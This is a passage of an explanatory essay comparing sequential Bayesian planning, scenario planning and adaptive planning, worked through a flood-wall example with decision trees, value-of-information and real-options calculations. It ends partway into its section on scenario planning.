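# How plans should be revised as uncertain events resolve: sequential decision-making and scenario planning

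## Plans, events and the order in which they arrive

Sequential decision-making is the study of choices made one after another, with events in between that the planner does not control. A government may design a sea defence to stand for a century, or a company may work for ten years on a new product. In that time, new measurements, price changes or rivals' actions may change what the planner should do next. Three traditions address this problem. Sequential Bayesian planning works out in advance what to do after every possible observation and picks the plan with the best expected result. It uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities as evidence arrives. Scenario planning builds a few contrasting, plausible accounts of the future, usually without probabilities, and tests plans against them. Adaptive planning chooses the first actions along with later options and the signals for switching to them.

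The three are easiest to compare using the idea of a contingent plan, which specifies what to do after each observation that may arrive. Decision theorists call this a policy. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins give the example of a plan to try Western Avenue but use Ashland if Western is blocked. A driver who has only decided to try Western Avenue has chosen a first step but not what to do if the road is blocked.

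### Why timing matters

Planning gets hard when someone has to make a lasting choice before learning the facts that bear on it. If people could reverse every choice without loss, they would have little to plan, because they could always do whatever looked best at the time. They could also settle everything on the first day if no new information ever came.

A choice is irreversible when nobody can undo it later, or when undoing it would take so much money or effort that this affects the choice itself. Building a concrete sea wall is irreversible even though a crew could demolish it, because the money spent on it can't be recovered. Not acting can be just as irreversible. Pryor and Collins describe a person who trusts a sunny forecast and sets out without an umbrella, and so can't use one when it starts to rain.

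Some information arrives only with time, but some future effects can be foreseen from events that have already happened. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) quotes an example from Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the effects reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. A planner in Benares who hears about the rain has roughly a week before its effects arrive. Wack called such developments predetermined elements, and they belong in every scenario the planner writes.

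Other facts become known only if someone gathers them. The driver finds out whether Western Avenue is blocked by driving there. Pryor and Collins wrote Cassandra, a computer program that builds contingent plans and treats gathering information and deciding as separate steps, so it has to plan for the gathering as it plans for everything else. If a flood authority neglects to install a tide gauge in its first year, for example, it will have no twenty-year record in year 20 and won't be able to use any branch of its plan that depends on that record.

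Waiting is the easiest way to learn, and planners who wait may learn more than they set out to discover. CoastAdapt's *Real options for coastal adaptation*, a guide for Australian coastal planners, points out that a town that delays building a sea wall may learn about the sea, better ways to build, and alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. But the guide also notes that homeowners and businesses benefit from knowing what will happen to their stretch of coast, and an authority that keeps its options open denies them that knowledge.

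### A flood wall

Suppose a flood authority has to protect a low-lying town. It can build a high wall now for 100, or a low wall for 60 with foundations strong enough that the wall can be raised in 20 years for another 50. The sea will rise either fast or slowly. The high wall protects the town in both cases. The low wall is enough for a slow rise, but if the sea rises fast and the authority hasn't raised the wall, flooding causes damage of 200.

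Shortly before the authority has to decide whether to raise the wall, tide gauges signal whether the rise is fast or slow. The signal is correct 80% of the time in either case. An amount of 50 in year 20 counts as 50 today, because discounting, which counts later money for less than present money, would complicate the sums without changing the structure of the problem.

The building costs come from a worked example in the UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, guidance for officials who appraise public projects. A decision tree lays out the choices and events in the order in which they occur. In words, the tree looks like this:

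- The authority builds the high wall and pays 100. The sea then rises fast or slowly, and the total is 100 either way.
- The authority builds the low wall and pays 60. Twenty years pass and the signal arrives.
  - The signal reads "fast".
    - The authority raises the wall. The total is 110, whatever the sea does.
    - The authority leaves the wall alone. The total is 60 if the rise is slow and 260 if it is fast.
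  - The signal reads "slow". The authority has the same two choices, with the same totals.

The repetition in the last line is important because it shows that the signal doesn't change the costs. The signal changes only how likely the fast rise looks when the authority chooses between a certain cost of 110 and a gamble that costs either 60 or 260.

The tree contains five contingent plans. One is to build high. The other four start with the low wall: raise it whatever the signal, never raise it, raise it only on "fast", or raise it only on "slow". The last of these makes little sense, but it is still a possible plan. Choosing the low wall therefore leaves a choice among four plans, which have different consequences for the budget and the town.

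Changing when the signal arrives changes the problem, even if every number stays the same. If the reading came before the authority had built anything, the authority would respond to bad news by building the high wall from the start, for 100 instead of 110. If the reading came a month after the last date for raising the wall, it would be worth nothing.

The tree omits the initial probability of a fast rise because the three traditions disagree about whether anyone can justify such a figure. The UK government's example, for simplicity, treats high and low climate change as equally likely.

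Real decisions about walls are more complicated. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* work through a similar choice between a standard and an upgradeable wall, and list the simplifications in their example: there are two decision points and two possible futures, the planner knows when new information will arrive, and that information completely resolves the uncertainty. A signal that is wrong one time in five removes only the last of these simplifications.

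### Three kinds of revision

People say a plan "changed" when quite different things have happened, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion about flexible planning.

Suppose the signal reads "fast" and the authority raises the wall, as the plan prescribes in that case. The authority is carrying out a planned branch, and nobody has revised any belief in a way that the plan had not allowed for. A newspaper might still report that the authority had changed course and spent 50 more than it first did.

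Suppose that in year 12 an engineer discovers that the gauge stands on sinking ground, so its signal is right perhaps 60% of the time. The authority then recalculates, which means keeping the tree's structure, putting in the new figure and working out again what to do on each reading. The answer may differ from the one in the plan. A planner who had listed every possible observation in advance, including this discovery, would never need to recalculate, because the plan would already contain the answer. Nobody writes such a list, so in practice people recalculate all the time.

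In the remaining case, the planner has to redraw the tree. For example, water may come up through the gravel under the wall and flood the town from behind, which no branch covers. Or the residents may decide that they care about the salt marsh on the seaward side, which no total in the tree includes. Bayes' rule can't help here, because it only moves probability among the listed possibilities and can't give any to a missing one. Cassandra has the same limit by design, because Pryor and Collins assume that the planner knows every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome of each.

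The Channel Tunnel shows what can happen when planners work from an incomplete list of possible events. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), most of the traffic forecasts for the tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after the opening in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the predictions. The omission came to light only after the tunnel was built, too late for a revised forecast to affect the decision to build it.

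Marchau and colleagues make much the same distinction in their procedure. They prepare some responses in advance, such as corrections to the plan or steps to protect it, and these leave the goals unchanged. They call for a "reassessment" of the whole plan when events undermine its goals or basic assumptions, and they expect this to go faster than the first round because the planners keep what they have learned.

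A planner can revise part of a plan before anything has gone wrong, by pretending that an assumption has already failed and asking what one would wish to have done. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) base a step of their method on this exercise and treat it as replanning.

### Signposts, triggers and deep uncertainty

A planner who intends to switch branches needs to know when. A signpost is a quantity or event that someone watches because it shows which future is unfolding, and a trigger is the value of a signpost at which a stated action or review must begin. For the flood authority, the signpost would be the mean sea level at the gauge, and the trigger might be a reading of 12 centimetres above today's level. Dewar and colleagues, who introduced signposts to this kind of planning, used "signpost" for both the event and the threshold. Marchau and colleagues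 separate the two, which is useful because an authority can watch the right quantity for decades without agreeing on the reading at which it will act.

A wall takes years to raise, so the trigger has to come well before the water reaches the top. The UK government's guidance therefore places the decision ahead of the threshold by the time needed for construction. It cites the plan for the Thames estuary, under which the Environment Agency checks its indicators every 5 years and updates the plan every 10. The agency monitors its own aims as well as the sea. Its indicators include the condition of the flood defences, the number of homes and the extent of wildlife habitat, and it also tracks changes in government policy.

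The parties to a decision face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The flood authority would face it if its scientists disagreed about how ice sheets melt, if nobody could defend a probability of fast sea-level rise, or if residents and taxpayers disagreed widely about how bad it would be for a town to flood.

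Marchau and colleagues place deep uncertainty at the far end of a scale. The lower levels include problems to which people can attach probabilities and, above those, problems with a few plausible futures but no probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the planner faces a great many plausible futures, or knows only that he does not know. The scale assigns each tradition its own kind of problem, perhaps too neatly. A committed Bayesian would reject this division, arguing that a planner who cannot settle on a probability still has to act, and that any action amounts to a bet.

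### Where the three traditions came from

The sequential tradition grew out of wartime statistics. At Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into a problem about testing that led their colleague Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis (Coleman, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*). Older tests fixed the number of observations beforehand. In the method Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the tester decides after each observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation. Richard Bellman came to the wider problem of decisions in many stages in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military. His colleague Ed Paxson suggested he work on it, according to the passages of Bellman's autobiography that Dreyfus collected.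 *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) set out the mathematics. Bellman looked for a rule that gives the best choice at each stage in the situation as it then stands, rather than a list of choices, because a list of just twenty yes-or-no choices can take more than a million forms. The rule is found by working back from the last decision. At Harvard Business School, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) combined starting probabilities, Bayes' rule, a value for each outcome, and a way to calculate what an observation is worth before making it.

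Scenario planning also began at RAND, partly in reaction to this kind of calculation. Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked there from 1947 to 1961, knew the mathematics of decisions well and, according to Farber and Lakhtakia, also knew its limits. He used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. In *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener later described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that show how a situation could come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. A scenario of this kind is close to a decision tree without the probabilities. The method moved into business at Shell, where the existing planning system covered six years and was based on the assumption that the future would be much like the past. In the mid-1960s, a planning exercise that extended to 2000 led planners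 to doubt that the oil market would stay predictable, and Wack and his colleagues turned to scenarios to change how managers understood their business.

Adaptive planning is younger and draws on both traditions. Dewar and colleagues developed their method at RAND for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War was ending. Planning for the most likely future no longer made sense, because no single future was very likely. Their advice was "to do what needs doing now and to watch for changes". Adaptive planning became a field around 2000. Warren Walker and two co-authors outlined a procedure for adaptive policies in 2001, and in 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the definition of deep uncertainty that most later writers use. Ten years later, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues focused on the timing of actions, with maps of the routes that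 stay open when a given measure stops working. Much of the work has concerned water and climate, which is one reason flood walls are such a common example.

### Where they part

Planners disagree most plainly about the probability left blank in the tree, that of the fast rise. A sequential Bayesian planner has to assign one, and will say that anyone who builds either wall has implicitly done so. Scenario planners would describe both possible sea levels in detail but decline to give them probabilities. Adaptive planners usually try many probabilities and look for a wall that does tolerably across them.

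An unforeseen event, such as water coming up through the gravel, is harder to plan for with any of these methods because the decision tree has no branch for it. Scenario planners hope that people who have practised imagining unfamiliar futures will recognise one sooner. Adaptive planners can reassess the plan if needed, but they can only choose signposts for developments they have thought to monitor.

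The two traditions also rely on human judgement at different stages. A fully worked contingent plan uses judgement at the start to set the numbers, which leaves the official in year 20 with little to decide. Scenario planning concentrates on preparing that official to decide. Which approach leads people to revise plans better is a psychological question that experiments can help answer.

It is harder to find out which method gives better results on real problems. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works, unless someone runs a competing plan alongside it. They tested whether planners found their method useful, which is weak evidence because people can find a method useful and still make the wrong decision.

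Finally, the town must decide whether the plan should oblige a future council to raise the wall when the trigger comes. The council in year 20 will not be the one that chose the low wall, and it may have better uses for the 50. A binding rule would protect the town from a council that finds excuses not to build, but it would also force the council to raise the wall against the sea even if engineers had since learned that the water was coming from underneath. Companies that promise to release AI systems in stages, with a check before each step, face a similar choice.

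## The case for working out the whole plan in advance

The flood authority has reason to decide now how to respond to the tide gauges in 20 years, even though it can't know what they will show and the council of that time will know more. It has to choose a wall this year, and which wall is better depends on what that later council will do after each possible reading. If the council raises the low wall when the gauges read "fast" and leaves it alone otherwise, the low wall may be the better buy. If the council would raise the wall whatever the gauges read, or never raise it, the high wall is cheaper.

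Sequential Bayesian planners work out the later decisions mainly to get the first one right. They can accept that the council may still have more to think about when the later decisions come.

### States, actions and observations

A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. For the authority, it covers which wall stands, how fast the sea is rising and how many decisions remain. An action is something the planner can do in a given state, such as raising the wall. An observation is what the planner sees, which may be less than the full state. For example, the authority sees the gauge reading but not the true rate of rise. The planner then specifies the cost of each action and the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

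Bellman based his solution on what he called the principle of optimality. Wherever the first decision has led, the rest of an optimal plan has to be the best plan for someone starting from that point. Otherwise the planner could swap in a better ending and improve the whole. For a planner who wants to keep costs down, the idea becomes this equation:

Vₙ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

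Here s is the present state, a is an action, and c(s, a) is the cost of taking that action in that state. A possible next state is written s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. The Σ means adding up over all the possible next states, and minₐ means picking the action that makes the bracket smallest. Vₙ(s) is the lowest expected cost the planner can achieve from s with n decisions left. An expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities.

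The cost with n decisions left depends on the cost with n − 1 left, so the planner must start at the end. With no decisions left, V₀(s) is the damage the final state brings. The planner then calculates V₁, V₂, and so on back to the present, which is why the method is called backward induction. Bellman's version maximises the value of the final state and has no running costs, but it works backward in the same way.

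In one of Bellman's examples, a miner owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time he uses the machine, it either brings up a fixed share of the gold in that mine or breaks for good, with known probabilities that differ between the mines. The best plan is a rule that, at each stage, sends the machine to the mine with the higher ratio of expected immediate gain to expected loss. As one mine empties, the miner switches to the other, but the plan doesn't set a date for the switch. Bellman warned that such a simple rule doesn't hold in more complicated problems.

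Learning comes in through Bayes' rule. After a reading of "fast", the authority's probability of a fast rise should be:

P(fast | "fast") = P("fast" | fast) × P(fast) ÷ P("fast")

The vertical bar means "given". The product of the two terms is the chance that the sea is rising fast and the gauges show it. The divisor is the total chance of getting that reading, including by mistake.

### Solving the flood-wall problem

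Suppose the authority puts the chance of a fast rise at 40%, and the gauges are right 80% of the time. The gauges will read "fast" correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and wrongly with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, for a total of 0.44. After a "fast" reading, the chance of a fast rise is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 0.73. After a "slow" reading, which has probability 0.56, the chance of a fast rise is (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ 0.56, or 0.14.

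The authority solves the last decision first. Leaving the low wall alone saves 50 and risks damage of 200, so raising it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fast rise is above one in four. The authority should therefore raise the wall after "fast" and leave it after "slow".

The authority can now compare the two walls. If it builds the low one, the total cost after "fast" is 110. After "slow", it is 60 plus a 0.14 chance of losing 200, or about 89 on average. Weighting these by 0.44 and 0.56 gives an expected cost of 98. The high wall costs 100, so the authority should build the low one.

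The other plans that start with the low wall all cost more. Raising the wall regardless of what the gauges read costs 110, never raising it costs 140, and raising it only when they read "slow" costs 152.

An economist who leaves the signal out of the comparison will recommend the high wall instead. Without a reading, the authority would do better to raise the low wall than to gamble on leaving it as it is, so the low wall costs 110 at best, against 100 for the high wall. The economist's only mistake, since the figures for costs and the sea are right, is to assume that the authority will have learned nothing new by year 20.

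The margin is small, however. With the same gauges, the high wall becomes the better choice if the initial chance of a fast rise is above about 43%. At the original 40%, it becomes the better choice if the gauges are right less than about 78% of the time. A planner who can't tell 40% from 45% shouldn't put much weight on the recommendation, but can still use the calculation to see which estimates are worth debating.

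It also helps if the gauges turn out to be less accurate than expected. If they are right only 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of a fast rise after a "slow" reading is 0.31. That is still above one in four, so the authority should raise the wall whatever the gauges read. The written instruction for "slow" is then wrong, but the authority can still use the one-in-four rule behind it to decide what to do.

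### What an observation is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves because an observation arrives before a decision. The authority's best plan has an expected cost of 100 without the signal and 98 with it, so the signal is worth 2. A perfect signal would let the authority pay 110 when the rise is fast and 60 when it is slow, for an expected cost of 80, so it would be worth 20.

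These figures depend on which walls the authority can still build. If it has already built the high wall, even a perfect gauge is worth nothing. If it has already built the low wall, the 80% gauge is worth 12, because it reduces the expected cost from 110 to 98. An authority that chooses the wall and the monitoring budget in separate meetings can easily get both wrong.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, a free observation cannot make things worse. The low wall example illustrates his short proof. Each entry below is the expected cost of an action after a given reading, multiplied by the probability of that reading.

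| | Reading "fast" | Reading "slow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wall | 48.4 | 61.6 | 110 |
| Leave it alone | 90.4 | 49.6 | 140 |
| Cheaper action for each reading | 48.4 | 49.6 | 98 |

An authority without the signal has to choose one row and take both of its entries. An authority with the signal can take the smaller entry in each column, so its total can't be higher than any row's total. If the same row has the smaller entry in both columns, the signal makes no difference.

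Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the general result in terms of expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Deciding after a free observation never has lower expected utility than deciding without it, and has higher expected utility if there is any chance that the observation will change the decision. Frank Ramsey sketched a version before Good did, in notes from the 1920s that he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version in a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

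The conditions matter in practice. The observation has to be free, and waiting for it must cost nothing. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check and so uses it up. And the planner has to be certain that whoever receives the observation will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If the authority expects a later council to ignore a "fast" reading, the low wall costs 140 and the gauges are useless.

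The theorem also depends on how people value acts. Skyrms shows that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which can recommend an act because it would be good news about something the act doesn't cause. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also doesn't carry over to planners who hold ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, attack the less obvious condition that an observation tells the planner exactly which of several mutually exclusive things is true. They imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. She can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes fairly confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If the hand points to an even number, she becomes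 fairly confident that it is odd. If someone offers her a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, looking first will lead her to buy the losing one.

Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this account of what someone learns from a glance. Either way, the example isn't a problem for the flood authority. Its gauges are wrong one time in five, but the official knows which word appeared on the screen, which is all the condition requires.

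Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms also extends the theorem to experiences that shift the planner's probabilities without making anything certain. The result still holds if she trusts her future opinions. For instance, supposing that she will later put the chance of a fast rise at 70%, she should put it at 70% now. The extension also covers the case where she learns nothing from outside and just thinks harder.

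### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The low wall's strong foundations give the authority such an option. If it later raises the wall, it will have paid 110 instead of 100, and the extra 10 is the price of keeping the choice open. With the signal, the option is worth 12, so the authority has a net gain of 2. Without the signal, the authority would raise the wall anyway and waste the extra 10.

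Economists came to this idea by studying irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wild area whose future value was uncertain. Development is permanent, but an area left wild can still be developed later. They found that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less at first, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Replacing an uncertain future with its average biases the comparison towards the irreversible choice.

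Chadès, Tarnopolskaya and colleagues, in *A comparison of adaptive management and real options approaches for environmental decisions*, count Arrow and Fisher's article among the early uses of "real options" in conservation. The name comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment became the standard account of the method for factories, mines and other physical assets.

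*Real Options Analysis*, a briefing note from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, lists three conditions for the method to be useful: the investment must be irreversible, the investor must have some freedom over when to make it, and waiting must bring valuable new information. In the note's example, investing today has an expected return of €25 million. Waiting to see whether conditions are good or bad raises the expected return to €37.5 million, because the investor can decline to invest if they are bad. An even chance of gaining €75 million or losing €25 million would produce both figures.

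But the return from waiting comes later, and the note discounts it at 7% a year. If the wait is 3 years, the return is worth €30.6 million today, so the investor should wait. If the wait is 8 years, it is worth only €22 million today, so the investor should go ahead now and accept the risk. On these figures, waiting and going ahead are about equal when the wait is 6 years.

Option value can justify starting a project early, though people often take it as an argument for delay and the example partly supports them. The briefing note gives equal space to both uses. A project that fails an ordinary cost comparison may still deserve its first stage if that stage keeps the project possible until its prospects are clearer. The low wall is worse than the high wall on a simple comparison, but better as the first stage of a plan.

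### Hammond's argument for expected utility

All these calculations rank plans by an average. But the town will live through only one future, and its residents may dread a flood far more than the figure of 200 reflects. A Bayesian planner can allow for this by giving the flood a number larger than 200, but will still weight each outcome by its probability and add the results. It isn't obvious that a rational person has to rank plans this way.

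The economist Peter Hammond tried to derive the requirement from the structure of decision trees. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates an argument he first made in 1988. He considers someone who may face any finite tree, with choices and events in any order, and asks when all of that person's choices could make sense as a way of avoiding predictable regret. Such regret comes from consequences that the person could have seen beforehand were worse than the alternative, not from bad luck. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 adds a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

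Hammond proves that a person can avoid such regret in every tree only if they can compare any two prospects and their preferences do not form cycles. A component shared by two lotteries must also not affect which one they prefer. For uncertain events, the equivalent requirement is the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer one act to another whether it rains or stays dry should prefer it before knowing the weather. Together with some further assumptions, including one that rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly, these requirements lead to choice by expected utility.

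Many people break these requirements in an experiment devised by Maurice Allais. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes it with 100 lottery tickets. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. The second is between a lottery in which 11 tickets pay $1 million and another in which ten pay $5 million, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. People often choose the certain $1 million in the first choice and the lottery with the $5 million prize in the second.

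Now suppose someone with these preferences, called Frieda in the paper, chooses only after learning whether the winning ticket is one of the 89 on which both options pay the same. If it isn't, she faces the same choice in both problems, between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. If she takes the million both times, she follows a plan in the second problem that she would have rejected at the start, and if she gambles both times, she does this in the first problem.

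Someone with Allais preferences also has a reason to avoid free information. As Ahmed and Salow point out, she might pay a dollar to choose before hearing about the draw, because she knows hearing about it could lead her to pick the option she now rejects.

Critics reject the premise that a later decision should depend only on what can still happen. On this premise, the two problems are the same once Frieda has heard about the draw, so she must treat them alike. Edward McClennen replied that she can carry out her original plan. Teddy Seidenfeld accepted that she will depart from it but denied that this makes her irrational, because a better course was never really open to her. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* combines the two replies into a dilemma. If Frieda cares about the risks she runs for their own sake, her later choice serves what she cares about at that point, and nobody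 has shown it to be a mistake. If she cares only about the money, she has no reason to abandon her plan halfway.

In some cases the past seems to matter. A council that can build a wall for only one of two equally deserving villages may prefer drawing lots to choosing one itself. After the draw it has the same options as before, but it would be wrong to draw again. A defender of Hammond could include "won a fair draw" in the description of the outcome, but a planner who can always add such details could make almost any choice look consistent.

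The premise seems reasonable for the flood authority. After 20 dry years, a council should decide about the next 20 using the evidence from those years, and the floods that could have happened but didn't are irrelevant. Hammond's argument is less convincing as a claim that every rational person must follow expected utility, but it does show that someone who departs from it must either abandon some plans midway or stick to them against their later preferences.

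### Hidden states and scenario trees

The authority sees only the gauge readings, not how fast the sea is actually rising. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. When part of the state is hidden, the planner can use a set of probabilities, called a belief, in its place, and Bellman's equation works as before with the belief as the state. The authority's belief starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.73 or 0.14.

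Chadès and colleagues describe how conservation scientists use this in adaptive management, a method in which managers learn about a population by managing it. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, has set hunting quotas for mallards while weighing several models of how the ducks' numbers change. When a manager doesn't know how often each of two treatments works, they can represent their belief about each as a count of successes and failures. Each trial adds one to a count, so the manager doesn't have to keep the full history.

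Multistage stochastic programming uses the same tree, but the planner writes down every decision on every path and has a computer solve them together as one large optimisation problem, instead of working backwards. The planner must make the same decisions on every path until a message arrives, a rule set out by Golub, Narita and Schmidt (2013) in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*. Without this rule, the computer would choose the high wall in futures where the sea rises fast and the low one where it rises slowly, before the planner could know which will happen.

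Stochastic programmers often call a path through the tree a "scenario", which causes confusion because scenario planners use the word differently. A stochastic programmer may use thousands of scenarios, often drawn at random by a computer, each with a probability, and nobody needs to read them. A scenario planner writes perhaps three or four, usually without probabilities, and wants managers to read them closely and argue about them. Leaving a possibility out of a stochastic program gives it zero probability, whereas scenario planners don't mean their set to be complete.

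### When the tree grows too large

The strongest practical objection to working out the whole plan in advance is that real decision trees are enormous. Suppose the gauges gave a "fast" or "slow" reading every four years, and the authority made a yes-or-no choice after each of five readings. A contingent plan would need a choice for each of 62 possible records of readings, so there would be more than four billion billion such plans. Backward induction avoids comparing whole plans by settling each decision separately, but the number of possible records still doubles with every reading, and after 20 readings it is over a million.

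Sometimes the planner can merge branches. If all the readings are equally reliable and their errors are independent, only the number of "fast" readings matters, and after 20 readings there are just 21 possibilities. This doesn't help when many quantities vary at once. Ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion states, a problem mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality.

Better algorithms have made it possible to solve larger problems. According to Chadès and colleagues, adaptive management used to handle fewer than 1,000 states and at most three rival models. Methods borrowed from artificial intelligence later solved a migratory shorebird problem with 800,000 states. For real options, analysts can simulate many possible futures and fit a formula that estimates the value of continuing from each point. This method can handle up to ten fluctuating quantities, but the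 answer depends on the formula they choose, and a flexible formula may fit random noise in the simulation.

Bellman suggested improving a crude policy in steps. The planner calculates the policy's results, then finds the best first action, assuming the crude policy will govern everything afterwards. Repeating this never makes the plan worse, at least by the model's standards. A planner who stops early has a better plan than the crude one, but it may not be the best.

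Another way to save work is to drop branches that seem too unlikely to matter. A probabilistic planner can at least estimate the resulting loss, but Pryor and Collins's Cassandra uses no probabilities, so it can't determine which outcomes are worth planning for. If a branch has a probability of one in a thousand and a loss of 200, leaving it out changes the expected loss by at most 0.2. Dropping branches this way is risky because people know least about the probabilities of rare events.

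Many planners instead solve a simplified problem, take the first action, and solve again when they know more. This answers much of the objection, because they never have to work out branches they don't reach. They can also correct the model as they go. The loss depends on how they simplify, and it may be small if the simplified problem still includes the later readings. Often, though, planners leave out future learning to make the calculation easier. Conservation scientists call this passive adaptive management, in which the manager uses whatever information turns up but never gives anything up to get it.

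Golub and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the value of learning into the gain from adjusting later decisions to what one has learned, and the further gain from having expected to learn when making the first decision. For the flood authority, all of the value comes from the second part. If it plans as though no reading will come, it builds the high wall and has nothing left to adjust when the reading arrives. It then loses the full 2, or 20 if the gauges are perfect.

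Expecting to learn matters less in some other problems. Golub and colleagues report that in most cost-benefit studies of climate policy, it makes little difference to how much to emit now, because spending on emission cuts and the buildup of gases in the air are both hard to reverse, and they push the decision in opposite directions. A planner can test for this by solving a small version of the problem twice, with the later reading and without it. If the first action is the same both times, replanning as events occur will probably be enough. If it differs, as with the two walls, the planner has to work out at least the main later branches before building anything.

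## The case for scenario planning

A planner can work out the main branches in advance only if they know what those branches are. In drawing its tree, the flood authority assumed that the council would be able to raise the wall in year 20. If the town has lost half its taxpayers by then, the authority will have solved the wrong problem, however careful its calculations. Scenario planners think long plans often fail this way, because people keep following them without noticing that the situation has changed.

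### What managers fail to notice

Wack (1985) made the best-known statement of this view in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles about his years at Shell. He accepted that forecasts are often accurate, and thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts can be accurate for years while managers learn to trust them. The forecasts then fail when the business changes, which is when managers need them most. American economic forecasters did well for more than half of the period from 1970, but went badly wrong on four occasions. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

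Wack didn't think better forecasting would solve this, because managers interpret whatever they hear using a mental model of their business. If the model is out of date, they can choose sensibly among the options they see and still miss the one they need. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) gives an extreme example. On 7 December 1941, a submarine captain returning to Pearl Harbor heard explosions onshore and, because he was still thinking in peacetime terms, guessed that workers were blasting a new road to Honolulu.

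Schoemaker had blamed overconfidence and tunnel vision 30 years earlier in *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. For example, when Brigadier General Billy Mitchell proposed that aircraft could sink battleships, the US Secretary of War offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while Mitchell tried to hit it.

In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, van der Heijden, a later head of Shell's scenario team, uses an idea from the neurophysiologist David Ingvar to explain how a story might help. People prepare for events by imagining how they will go, as a job applicant rehearses answers before an interview. These "memories of the future" affect what people notice later, even if events turn out differently. If this is right, a manager who has worked through a story about an oil shortage should recognise the early signs of one sooner. In *Re‐perceiving the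 future through the lens of the past*, Schwartz (1992) describes preparing people to recognise surprises and act on them as one of the main purposes of scenario planning.

Kahn had already answered the complaint that such stories may have little to do with reality. Farber and Lakhtakia quote his reply that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". If a scenario is unrealistic, he argued, critics should attack that scenario and not the method. Even an unrealistic scenario can be useful, because people learn by working out why it couldn't happen. This is a fair defence of imagination, but it also makes the method hard to fault, because it never treats a bad scenario as evidence against the method.

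### From a question to four stories

The usual method is called "intuitive logics". Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it the standard one and trace it to Kahn and Wack. Participants rely mainly on their own judgement about how causes fit together, whereas a forecaster would run a model. The details vary, and *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) says that people in the field can't agree on even the most basic terms. The flood authority could follow a version close to the one that Schwartz, another former head of Shell's team, set out in a 1991 book.

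A scenario exercise would begin by setting the question, which is which wall to build this year, and a horizon. Schoemaker and Phadnis advise looking further ahead and more widely than the organisation normally does, so the authority might choose 40 years and include the town's economy as well as the sea. Before the first meeting, a facilitator would interview the participants. Van der Heijden suggests asking which three questions they would put to an oracle. The engineer might ask about ice sheets, and the treasurer whether people will still want to live in the town.

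The group then lists the driving forces, which are the causes that could change the answer. It starts with local ones, building costs and the state of the old defences, and then considers wider ones: storms, insurance, government grants and migration. Every story has to include Wack's predetermined elements. For the town, these include the sea, which past warming will keep raising for decades, and the older population, since everyone who will be over 40 at the planning horizon is already alive.

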